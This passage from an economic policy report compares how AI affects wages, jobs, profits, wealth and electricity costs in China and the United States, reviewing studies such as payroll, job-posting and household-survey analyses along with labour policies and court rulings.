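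The state can also instruct the companies it owns. In February, the head of the agency that supervises the central government's companies told them to promote AI across sectors, as China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reported. These companies have opened more than 1,000 of their operations to AI projects, according to Zhu and Zhang. This could help a lot if an AI company is struggling to find its first customer.

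This answers part of Ding's argument. Shared bases make AI cheaper to try, and a state-owned mine can show private mines that AI works. Both help less when a small factory has nobody on staff who could run the system. Orders can also produce adoption without use, since a manager who has to report progress on AI might buy a chatbot that nobody uses, and the purchase would still count.

There are also signs that AI is spreading slowly in parts of the state sector, where orders should work best, but the evidence is anecdotal and mixed. Bob Chen, a Chinese venture investor, told ChinaTalk that the civil service still relies heavily on paper, CDs and even floppy disks for security reasons, and that most officials' work consists of dealing with people. But a former organiser for the Communist Youth League said that, by late 2025, over four-fifths of their speeches and meeting summaries came from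 DeepSeek.

The diffusion debate also tends to assume that the AI used in each country was developed there. CSIS notes that Airbnb, an American company, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service. A survey would count this as American adoption, although it is also a success for a Chinese developer.

### Hopes and fears

In surveys, Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI than Americans. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Both shares had risen by about four or five points since 2022.

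Ipsos surveys people online and warns that its samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. This probably inflates the Chinese figure, but it can't explain the whole gap. If the sample represented only half of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other half thought AI does more good than harm, the national share would still be about 42 percent, slightly above the American one.

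People who are optimistic about AI can still fear for their jobs. The Tencent Research Institute, which belongs to one of China's largest AI companies, surveyed more than 3,000 internet users in September 2025. ChinaTalk reports that nearly 80 percent worried AI would devalue their professional skills, and that younger people were more anxious about work. In another survey, published by the Party's main newspaper, 71.59 percent of young respondents were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". That question combines two worries, so a graduate who can't find work for reasons unrelated to AI might well say yes.

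In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 64 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Pew asked about the whole country, while Tencent asked about people's own skills, so the two surveys don't show that Americans are less worried than the Chinese.

Pew found in 2025 that 44 percent of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent did not. The survey did not include China. Other polls regularly find that more than 90 percent of Chinese people say they support their government, but many may not feel free to say otherwise.

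Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this with list experiments, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the Party. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive one, but nobody has revealed their own view. Measured this way, support for the Party fell to between 50 and 70 percent.

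A poll that directly asked Chinese people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI would probably have the same problem. Whether AI products are useful is a less sensitive question, although AI is a national priority and state media praise it constantly. Even if fear inflated the Ipsos result by as much as it inflated support for the Party (roughly 20 to 40 points), the true share would be 43 to 63 percent. Answers about jobs are probably more honest, since the Party's newspaper publishes them.

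The two countries' recent economic growth also matters. Adjusted for inflation, output per person in China was roughly six times as high in 2024 as in 2000, while in the United States it rose by well under half. Most Chinese adults have seen new technology arrive along with higher incomes, so they have reason to expect the same from AI. Their optimism may therefore reflect the past 25 years more than their views of AI or AI policy. It may also fade, since ChinaTalk finds that slower growth has made young people doubt promises about the future, including those about AI.

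The 83 percent figure does not show that China shares the benefits of AI more widely, because Ipsos asked for an opinion about AI products in general, not whether respondents' own pay had risen or their bills had fallen. A Shanghai office worker who agreed in 2024 may have been thinking of a translation app, the national economy or a promotion they hoped to get. To find out whether that worker has gained, a researcher would need to know their pay, hours and living costs before and after their employer began using AI, and how similar workers elsewhere did.

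## Studies of wages and jobs

Few data sets record both what a worker earns and whether the worker's employer uses AI. Most economists therefore start from AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Exposure is high for translators and low for roofers. Researchers list the tasks in each occupation, ask experts or language models which ones AI could handle, and check whether pay and employment have changed differently in the most exposed jobs than in others.

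Exposure is a rough guide to AI's effect on jobs because it doesn't measure whether people use AI. An accountant whose employer has banned chatbots counts as just as exposed as one who uses them all day. Many exposed jobs are also at technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, so some of these jobs would have become scarcer even without AI. In *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a review from Peking University, Li and Wang (2026) conclude that AI's effect on inequality depends partly on whether employers adopt it, and they call for better measures of adoption.

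### Small wage gains in China up to 2022

Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, count job advertisements instead of using exposure scores. They used 73 keywords to collect about 1.6 million AI-related postings from Chinese recruitment sites between 2016 and 2024, then measured AI hiring in each city each year. They matched the cities to the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey that runs every two years, which gave them 6,905 observations of non-farm wage earners aged 18 to 60. They compared each city with itself over time, after allowing for national and regional trends.

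Wages rose slightly more where AI hiring grew. An extra 1,000 AI job postings in a city was associated with wages 0.19 percent higher, or about 90 yuan a year for the average worker in the sample, who earned 48,398 yuan after tax. AI hiring varied so much between cities that a difference of one standard deviation, about 12,400 postings, was associated with wages 2.4 percent higher.

Women accounted for nearly all of the gain, and men's wages showed no measurable change. The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 percent for women, while its introduction gives 0.5 to 3 percent. The detailed results support the wider range. Women's wages rose by 0.46 percent for every 1,000 extra postings, 0.80 percent for every 1,000 extra job titles and 3.12 percent for every 1,000 extra companies advertising AI jobs. The last figure is higher mainly because 1,000 companies is a much bigger change than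 1,000 postings. The average respondent's city had only 919 companies advertising for AI staff.

Women gained mostly in clerical, service and production jobs. Fang and colleagues think AI takes over routine parts of this work and makes the rest, such as dealing with customers, more valuable. That may be right, but well-paid engineers also spend money in restaurants, shops and clinics, which employ many women. Women's wages could therefore rise in a city that attracted engineers, even if the women working in those places didn't use AI.

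The gains are also statistically significant only in four groups of cities where AI companies cluster, around Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu. The best estimate for other cities was larger, at 2.1 percent per 1,000 postings compared with 0.42 percent in the clusters, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero. The study is therefore decent evidence of gains in the big AI cities but provides little evidence about the rest of the country.

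The wage data end in 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November, so any gains came from older kinds of AI, such as image recognition and recommendation software. The sample also includes only people with wages, so a worker who lost a job to automation would have dropped out of it. Fang and colleagues call their results associations, since a booming city may both hire AI staff and pay everyone more.

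### Lower advertised pay in Beijing after 2022

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, cover the next two years and find that pay fell. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University, gathered about 5 million Beijing job postings from 2018 to 2024 and used five language models to rate 1,605 occupations for exposure to generative AI. They then scored each neighbourhood by the jobs employers had advertised there in 2018, so that hiring decisions after ChatGPT's release could not affect the score.

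Their main test is a difference-in-differences comparison of 1,383 neighbourhoods between 2020 and 2024. It asks whether advertised pay fell further after 2022 in the more exposed neighbourhoods. For each standard deviation of exposure, the estimated change in the logarithm of pay was −0.140, or −0.151 after adjusting for other shocks to the city's economy. Converting the second figure to a percentage gives:

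e^(−0.151) − 1 = −0.14

So pay was about 13 or 14 percent lower. If two neighbourhoods one standard deviation apart in exposure both advertised jobs at 15,000 yuan a month at first, and pay in the less exposed one didn't change, pay in the other would have fallen to about 12,900 yuan.

Pay had moved similarly in more and less exposed neighbourhoods between 2020 and 2022, as the method requires. The researchers also shuffled the exposure scores randomly among neighbourhoods 500 times, and only two shuffles produced a more extreme result than the real scores. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though this doesn't show that AI caused it.

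One problem is that the study measures advertised pay, which depends on the mix of jobs advertised. Suppose employers in a neighbourhood advertise 50 senior jobs at 20,000 yuan and 50 junior ones at 10,000, for an average of 15,000. The next year they advertise only 30 senior jobs, with everything else unchanged. The average falls by more than 8 percent, to 13,750 yuan, although nobody's salary has changed. Fewer senior openings would still be bad news for job seekers.

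Beijing also went through other changes in these years, including a crackdown on technology companies, the end of pandemic restrictions and a property slump. To adjust for each of these, He and colleagues used the share of a neighbourhood's 2018 job postings that were in the industries it affected. For the crackdown, those industries were information technology and software. This measure treats a small software company the same as a giant like Alibaba, although regulators mainly targeted the giants. Average pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods also peaked in 2021, during the crackdown and a year before ChatGPT was released.

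The choice of date is harder to defend. OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in China, and the rules allowing Chinese companies to open their own chatbots to the public took effect only in August 2023. Yet the estimated fall in pay was largest in 2023, at about 17.5 percent. In 2024, when more people in China had access to chatbots, it shrank to about 10 percent and was no longer statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that workers and employers were adapting, but a temporary shock to the technology industry would produce much the same pattern. AI could still have contributed, because some Beijing companies did use ChatGPT unofficially and others may have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve.

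A second test, based on the mix of industries in each neighbourhood, also showed a fall in pay, but neighbourhoods were already following different trends before 2022. The researchers advise caution about this test.

They call their main finding a "high-skill trap", in which AI makes expert work easier and too many graduates compete for the work that remains. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that pay fell. They tested whether pay fell further after 2022 in exposed neighbourhoods where workers were more educated or the job market was more crowded, and neither result was statistically significant.

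### Routine jobs, robots and income gaps

Niño Zarazúa and Wang (2026), in *Automation Exposure, Occupational Mobility, and Income Inequality in China*, a working paper from SOAS University of London, look at automation more broadly. They use the same household survey as Fang and colleagues, from 2014 to 2022, and give each occupation a score for routine task intensity. One common version of the score is:

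ln(routine) − ln((analytical + interpersonal) / 2)

A job that rates 4 for routine tasks and 2 for each other type of task scores 0.69, while a job with equal ratings scores zero.

In China, people in more routine occupations earned less, and the losses were larger for older and more educated workers. Losses were also larger for those on middle and high incomes, which narrowed the income gap among routine workers. In the United States and Europe, automation has tended to shrink the middle of the pay scale. Niño Zarazúa and Wang think China differs because much of its routine work is in fairly well-paid office, technical and factory jobs.

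Workers in provinces more exposed to imported industrial robots had higher incomes. Robots may have made factories productive enough to pay more. But when a province is upgrading its industry, robot purchases and wages will probably rise together, so the robots may not have caused the higher incomes.

Clerks who do routine work fare badly in Niño Zarazúa and Wang's paper, while female clerks gain in the study by Fang and colleagues, which uses the same survey. These findings are compatible because Niño Zarazúa and Wang compare occupations, while Fang and colleagues compare cities as their AI hiring changes. A clerk could earn less than a teacher and still get a small raise when AI companies move in. Neither paper offers much evidence on generative AI, which is good at some of the analytical work that the routine score classes as safe. A programmer, for example, would score low for routine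 work but high on most measures of exposure to chatbots.

Yuan, Han and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Occupational Income Inequality*, find that income gaps within occupations widened more in provinces with more AI patent applications. Their data cover only 31 provinces and five survey years, ending in 2022. Patents also show where companies and universities file claims to inventions, not where workers use them. I would give this result little weight compared with the household evidence.

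### Young workers in the United States

American researchers have better employment data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They find no widespread job loss. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

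The 19 percent figure compares employment among young workers in exposed jobs with employment among young workers in other jobs, so it does not mean that a fifth of young programmers lost their jobs. Suppose each group had 100 workers in 2022 and the second group has since grown to 110. A gap of 19 percent would put the first group at about 89, and almost half of the gap would come from growth in the second group.

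The gap has grown to 16 percent, according to the November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper, which uses data up to September of that year. The estimate adjusts for shocks to individual companies, so a company that shrank its whole workforce would not by itself have created a gap. The result also held when they excluded technology companies or jobs that people can do from home. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than helping people do it, and it affected employment much more than pay.

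Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide the strongest evidence so far that AI is hurting a particular group of workers, but they describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The pattern weakens when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, up to September 2026. It compares young workers with people aged 30 to 49. One set of estimates gives these changes in employment between an earlier base period and the 15 months from July 2025:

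| | Most exposed occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25 | +0.2% | +8% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | +9% | +4% |

Young people did worse in exposed jobs than in others, while older workers did better in them. Combining the four figures gives a relative decline of about 12 percent for the young. Two other sets of estimates give about 7 percent. But the number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed. They missed out on growth that other workers enjoyed, which is a real loss for graduates who wanted those jobs but far from mass displacement. Because the survey is much smaller than ADP's records, the 0.2 percent change could easily be a fall or a rise of several percent.

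Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the same government survey to study unemployment. They expected any damage to show up in the summer of 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work and AI use had become common. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly more than among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

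These results conflict less than they seem to. If a graduate who hoped to write software takes a hotel job instead, Fairlie and Wu would count that person as employed, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues would find one fewer young worker in a job exposed to AI. AI could therefore push young people into other work without raising their unemployment rate. The household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

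The evidence on American pay is thinner. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, which are closer to real use than an exposure score. They find a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations with the most use, and no change in employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, so they apparently mean that pay itself, rather than wage growth, is several percent lower than it would have been.

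That is nearly the reverse of the payroll study, which found changes in jobs and little change in pay. Edlich and Slok also find the largest losses among the lowest earners and none among the highest, whereas He and colleagues think AI has hurt Beijing's most educated workers. The results may differ because Edlich and Slok compare 321 whole occupations. An occupation's average pay rises when employers hire fewer beginners and falls when experienced people leave, even if nobody's pay changes. Few low-paid service jobs involve much use of Claude, so Edlich and Slok's figure of 24.3 percent for service workers may also depend on a handful of occupations. Given these limitations, I trust the payroll records more.

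Dating the effect from ChatGPT's release is also a problem in the United States, even though ChatGPT was available there. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the decline to before the release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand, and many of them were already overstaffed. These conditions explain an early decline well, but they explain less well why the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, or why older workers in the same occupations were not affected.

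### China's plans for wages and training

The Chinese government has responded with plans for jobs, wages and skills. In June 2026 the State Council issued a five-year employment strategy that aims to develop new AI-related jobs and protect employment in labour-intensive industries (Huang, 2026, *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that aims to develop new AI-related jobs*). The labour ministry followed in July with a plan for wages and skills (Li, 2026, *China targets wage reform to shield labour market from AI disruptions*). The ministry promises to promote collective wage bargaining in private companies, expand vocational training and direct more pay to frontline workers. It wants state-owned enterprises to restrain "excessively high earnings" but pay more for scarce technical skills. It will also improve the way minimum wages are adjusted and begin research on a minimum wage law.

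Collective bargaining may help less in China than elsewhere. China allows only unions that belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Party leads, and local officials who want companies to adopt AI have little reason to encourage unions to bargain hard. Changes to minimum wages are easier to enforce, but they would not help the well-paid Beijing graduates in the Tsinghua study.

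The most detailed document came in October. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that it sets out 18 tasks in six areas. In the full text, the State Council's General Office tells officials to introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and to be careful about its scope and pace in labour-intensive industries. If an AI project in a field with controlled market entry could cause a large shock, the officials reviewing it must assess the risk to jobs. The office also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs.

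Much of this is advice. The text does not specify how long the buffer period should last or what happens to a company that skips it, and it does not require officials to reject a project that fails its risk assessment. It is also hard to reconcile with AI Plus. Heads of state-owned companies have orders to spread AI quickly and are now told to avoid hurting employment as well, and adoption is much easier to report to a superior than jobs saved.

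Officials also point to new occupations and job postings. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that China recognised 72 new occupations in five years, including AI trainer, and that new AI-related postings on the recruitment platform Maimai rose 789 percent in the first seven months of 2026. Recognising an occupation does not create jobs, and postings on one platform can rise because companies add "AI" to the titles of jobs they would have advertised anyway. Fang and colleagues counted postings on many sites and found that AI hiring in 2024 was still below its peak of 2018 and 2019.

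### Court rulings on dismissals

Chinese courts have given some workers more concrete help. In a widely reported case, a court in Hangzhou found that a company broke the law by dismissing an employee after automating the job, according to the Russian technology site iXBT.com. 東洋経済オンライン's *AI大国を目指す中国が｢AIリストラ｣を許さない理由* (2026), a Japanese version of a New York Times article, treats a ruling of this kind as a sign of what the government wants. Jumali's *AI Gantikan Pekerjaan, Perusahaan China Justru Kena Denda Rp686 Juta* (2026) reports that a Chinese company had to pay a worker it dismissed over AI the equivalent of 686 million Indonesian rupiah, roughly $40,000.

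Under China's Labour Contract Law, an employer can dismiss a worker with notice if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. If a company's own decision to automate doesn't count as such a change, and no other ground applies, the dismissal is unlawful and the worker can ask for the job back or for double the normal severance pay. Normal severance is a month's pay for each year of service, so a worker who earned 20,000 yuan a month for five years would get 200,000 yuan instead of 100,000.

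These rulings make dismissal more expensive but do not stop a company from automating. It can still retrain people, stop hiring or wait for staff to leave. The rulings therefore protect people who already have contracts but not graduates looking for work. If AI affects young workers in China as it seems to in the United States, dismissal law could shift more of the burden onto them. Chinese court decisions also don't generally bind other courts, although lower courts pay attention to cases that higher courts publicise. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) points out that the push to adopt AI comes from the country's top leaders and that the economy is sluggish, which leaves workers vulnerable whatever the courts decide.

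### American measures

Most American employees have less protection against dismissal. Except in Montana, a private employer can usually dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so replacing someone with AI is legal unless it breaks a contract or a specific law, such as the ban on discrimination. The federal WARN Act of 1988 requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. New York requires 90 days' notice, and since March 2025 the state has asked employers on its notice form whether automation contributed. A company that replaces its staff a few at a time may never have to file a notice.

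Federal policy on AI and jobs has concentrated on training and data. The AI Action Plan recommended funding for rapid retraining, tax-free treatment of employer-paid AI training, and a Labor Department research hub to study AI's effects on work. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. State lawmakers have focused more on how employers use AI to manage people. California's legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Colorado's new AI law will apply to hiring.

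American unions can bargain independently and strike, which is how Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023. But only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and few of those members are young programmers. On paper, Chinese employees with contracts have more protection from dismissal over AI than most Americans do, but nobody has yet shown that this keeps more people in work.

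### The effect of state direction on workers

None of these studies isolates the effect of state direction. Fang and colleagues considered using the 2017 national AI plan as the event in a difference-in-differences study but decided against it because the plan covered the whole country, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The study by He and colleagues examines the arrival of a technology, and an American company chose the release date. The American studies don't test a policy either.

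Comparing results across the two countries would not isolate the effect of policy. The 14 percent in Beijing refers to advertised pay in more exposed neighbourhoods, while the 19 percent in the United States refers to the number of young people in exposed jobs. Even if studies in the two countries had identical designs, their results would reflect differences in growth, education and the kinds of work people do, along with any effect of policy.

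The closest attempt is a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues, which Yuan and colleagues summarise. Fan and colleagues studied the effect of China's AI pilot zones, cities the government chose to test AI policies and applications. They found that the zones raised companies' labour share, the part of a company's income that goes to its workers. They attribute the rise to AI creating more jobs than it replaced and raising workers' productivity more than the return on capital.

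That is encouraging, but a rising labour share does not always mean that workers are better off. If a company's income falls from 100 million yuan to 90 million while its wage bill stays at 50 million, the labour share rises from 50 to 56 percent even though total pay has not changed. The government also tended to pick cities that were already strong in AI, such as Beijing and Shenzhen. The other cities had their own AI plans and funds, so the comparison measures the effect of adding pilot status to existing state direction, not the effect of state direction compared with leaving AI to the market.

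Compute vouchers might allow a better test, since cities began issuing them at different times. A researcher with payroll records could check whether pay and hiring changed after a city began issuing vouchers, and whether young workers fared differently from older ones. Cities choose when to issue vouchers, so the timing would not be random, but the study would at least track workers under an actual policy. China has no public equivalent of the ADP records. The October guidelines call for a special survey of AI's effects on employment, which could supply some of the missing data if the government lets outside researchers use the results.

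## Who receives the profits and savings and who bears the costs

Wages are only one way that people gain or lose from AI. Suppose an Ohio law firm pays $100,000 a year for AI tools and saves $300,000 on contract review. The developer pays much of the $100,000 to the companies that supply its chips and data centres. The law firm's partners keep the other $200,000 unless competition forces them to lower their fees. Governments tax the remaining profits and may spend the money on people with no connection to the firm. Clients who pay lower fees also gain. So do people who use free chatbots at home, but income statistics don't include this benefit.

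### Profits in the United States

American AI developers take in a lot of money but have kept little of it. Stanford HAI put annualised revenue in early 2026 at about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing power in 2025, more than its revenue that year. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026).

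The profits from AI have gone mainly to suppliers. Nvidia kept more than half of its revenue as net profit in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Companies that only use AI have profited less. TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist who co-wrote the study of Claude use and wages, finds no financial payoff so far outside the technology industry. This doesn't rule out savings, since a company that passes them on to its customers would not report higher profits.

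Shareholders have gained much more than they would have from profits alone, because share prices also reflect what investors expect AI to earn later. *China's AI Policies* found that the ten most valuable companies on US exchanges in June 2026 were all technology companies with large interests in AI, and that together they made up 34 percent of the value of listed US companies. Adding Intel, AMD, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic raised the share to about 38 percent. A similar list for China, including Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek, came to about 23 percent.

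The Chinese figure is rough. It leaves out Huawei, which has no market price. It is also based on a total value of about $10.5 trillion for listed Chinese companies, but shares on the mainland exchanges alone passed 100 trillion yuan (about $14 trillion) in August 2025, so the true share could be lower.

Wider definitions of an AI company produce bigger numbers. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, finds that 41 AI-related companies make up 48.68 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The 41 include eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Both counts also include a company's entire value, even if it earns most of its money from phones or online shopping.

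The gains can also disappear quickly. 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Bloomberg analysis, reports that the S&P 500 gained nearly $32 trillion between ChatGPT's release and early November 2026, with ten AI-related companies accounting for more than half. By the middle of that month, a sell-off had cut the value of AI stocks by $6 trillion, according to International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026).

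### Who owns the shares

Rich households own most American shares. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) cites Federal Reserve data showing that the wealthiest 1 percent held 51 percent of stocks and mutual fund shares in the second quarter of 2026, while the bottom half held less than 1 percent.

In the first quarter, the bottom half of households by wealth held 1.1 percent of household-owned corporate equities and mutual fund shares, and the next 40 percent held 11.6 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series, which leaves about 87 percent for the top tenth. If AI raised the value of these holdings by $1 trillion and everyone's portfolio grew at the same rate, the top tenth would gain about $65,000 per household and the bottom half about $160.

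These series somewhat exaggerate the concentration because they leave out shares in workplace retirement plans such as 401(k)s, which are more widely held. In 2025, 56 percent of families owned some stock, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58 percent in 2022 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*).

State pension funds also hold at least $578 billion in AI stocks, according to a nonprofit's estimate reported in *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI Stocks* (Ehsan, 2026). A retired teacher with a traditional state pension usually gets the same monthly payment whether Nvidia's share price doubles or halves. The state can contribute less if the fund does well, and taxpayers cover most of the shortfall if it does badly. 凤凰网's conclusion that almost every American with a retirement account owns a piece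 of AI is therefore misleading for many public employees.

American wealth has become more concentrated during the AI boom. The top 1 percent held 31.7 percent of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, mainly because of rising share prices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) gives a newer figure of 32.5 percent, the highest since the series began in 1989, and puts the bottom half's share at 2.3 percent.

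The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that income inequality, by contrast, decreased slightly. Median family income rose 7 percent after inflation, while the mean fell 6 percent. But *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the median net worth of the richest tenth rose 31 percent to $3.6 million. The Fed measures income in the year before each survey, so the 2022 figures cover 2021, an unusually good year for selling assets at a profit. It also doesn't count a rise in the value of unsold shares as income, so a study that looked only at income could miss most of what shareholders have gained from AI.

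### The price war in China

Chinese developers have made less money for their owners, partly because there are so many of them. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, roughly 40 percent of the world total, according to ChinaTalk. Many were nearly identical, so customers could switch easily and developers had to compete on price.

In May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model for 1 yuan per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). Alibaba soon cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan per million tokens to 0.5, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. For a company that fed 100 million tokens a month into Qwen-Long, the monthly bill would have fallen from 2,000 yuan to 50. ChinaTalk reports that the price war cut the cost of using models by more than 90 percent across the market.

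Customers responded to the price cuts by using AI models far more. Chinese public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024, so the annual rate was almost ten times as high. If customers paid a tenth of the old price for ten times as many tokens, developers would earn the same revenue while running many more chips. The price cuts and the growth in use didn't cover exactly the same period, but the example shows how a product can be a poor investment even when its use is growing quickly.

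Competition was only one reason prices fell. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reports that the price of using a model as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, as models and chips became more efficient. Chinese prices would therefore have fallen a lot even with only a few developers. The crowded market probably made them fall sooner and left less profit for the developers that survived.

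Some of the savings went abroad. In February 2026, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. When a Chinese city invests in a developer that sells below cost or gives its model away, the city may be subsidising a software company in California.

Investors bore much of the cost. ChinaTalk describes developers raising money at lower valuations, changing businesses or shutting down. In two years, 80,000 AI companies dissolved or deregistered. Beraja and colleagues, using a broad definition, found about 1.4 million AI companies, so fewer than 6 percent closed if the two counts are comparable. Many of these companies were probably tiny, so the number of closures is a poor measure of how much money investors lost.

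State subsidies can also reduce investors' returns. CSIS argues that competition for local support lowers profits, and that uncertainty about how long support will last makes investors pay less for shares. About a third of supported industries received support for only one year, while a quarter received it for more than a decade. In January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla.

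Lower share prices limit the fortunes Chinese AI creates, but they don't make anyone else richer. They also matter less to the typical Chinese family. In a 2019 survey by China's central bank, homes made up 59 percent of urban households' assets, while shares made up only about 1 percent. Foreigners also own part of the industry. The Dutch company Prosus, for example, holds nearly a quarter of Tencent.

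### Idle data centres and local debt

State-owned capital supplied most of the new money in Chinese venture funds in 2024, so the public shares in the funds' losses. Founders who have promised to buy back shares bear some of the rest. Local governments also lose money on data centres that few customers use. ChinaTalk reports that many of the facilities built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the race to build models "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

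An empty data centre costs almost as much to own as a full one, because interest and depreciation on the building and machines continue regardless of use. To cover those costs at 25 percent occupancy, the owner would have to charge four times as much per chip as at full occupancy, which customers won't pay during a price war. The loss then falls on the owner, the state bank that lent the money, or the local government that provided cheap land and power.

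These losses come on top of heavy local debt. China's finance ministry put local governments' hidden debt, which they owe outside their official budgets, at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023. The International Monetary Fund, which counts more of the debt of local financing companies, estimated roughly four times as much. Most of this money paid for roads, land and housing rather than AI. The National AI Industry Investment Fund equals 0.4 percent of the finance ministry's figure. Nobody has published a total for local debt from AI projects, so it's impossible to say how much residents will eventually lose through higher charges or poorer services.

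American local governments take risks too, mostly by giving up tax revenue. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, exempts their equipment from sales tax. The state legislature's research agency, JLARC, estimated that the exemption saved companies $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Some of these companies would have built in Virginia anyway, so the state may have given up part of that money without gaining any extra investment.

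### Data centres and electricity bills

The best evidence that data centres raise American electricity bills comes from PJM, the grid operator for Washington, D.C., and 13 states from New Jersey to parts of Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power companies promise to have enough generating capacity available, and customers pay for these promises through their bills. PJM's independent market monitor reran the auction for the year from June 2025 without existing and expected data centres. It found that they accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost.

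That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay part of it. Much of the money goes to the owners of power plants that already existed, so AI has in effect transferred money from electricity customers to power companies' shareholders. Over three successive auctions, the monitor attributed about $23 billion to data centres. The estimate assumes that power companies would have made the same offers without the extra demand. Some might have closed old plants instead, which would have raised prices anyway.

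Growing demand for electricity doesn't always raise its price. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared US states from 2019 to 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew more. A grid has large fixed costs, such as power lines, and a new customer can help pay for them. If a utility has $1 billion of fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour towards those costs. If a data centre increases sales to 12.5 billion kilowatt-hours without requiring new equipment, that falls to 8 cents.

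These findings are compatible because the effect depends on how much spare capacity a grid has. The state comparison also ends in 2024, before the most expensive PJM auctions. In its 2024 study, JLARC found that Virginia's data centres were paying their share of current costs, but that meeting future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Regulators can change who pays. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission ordered large new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

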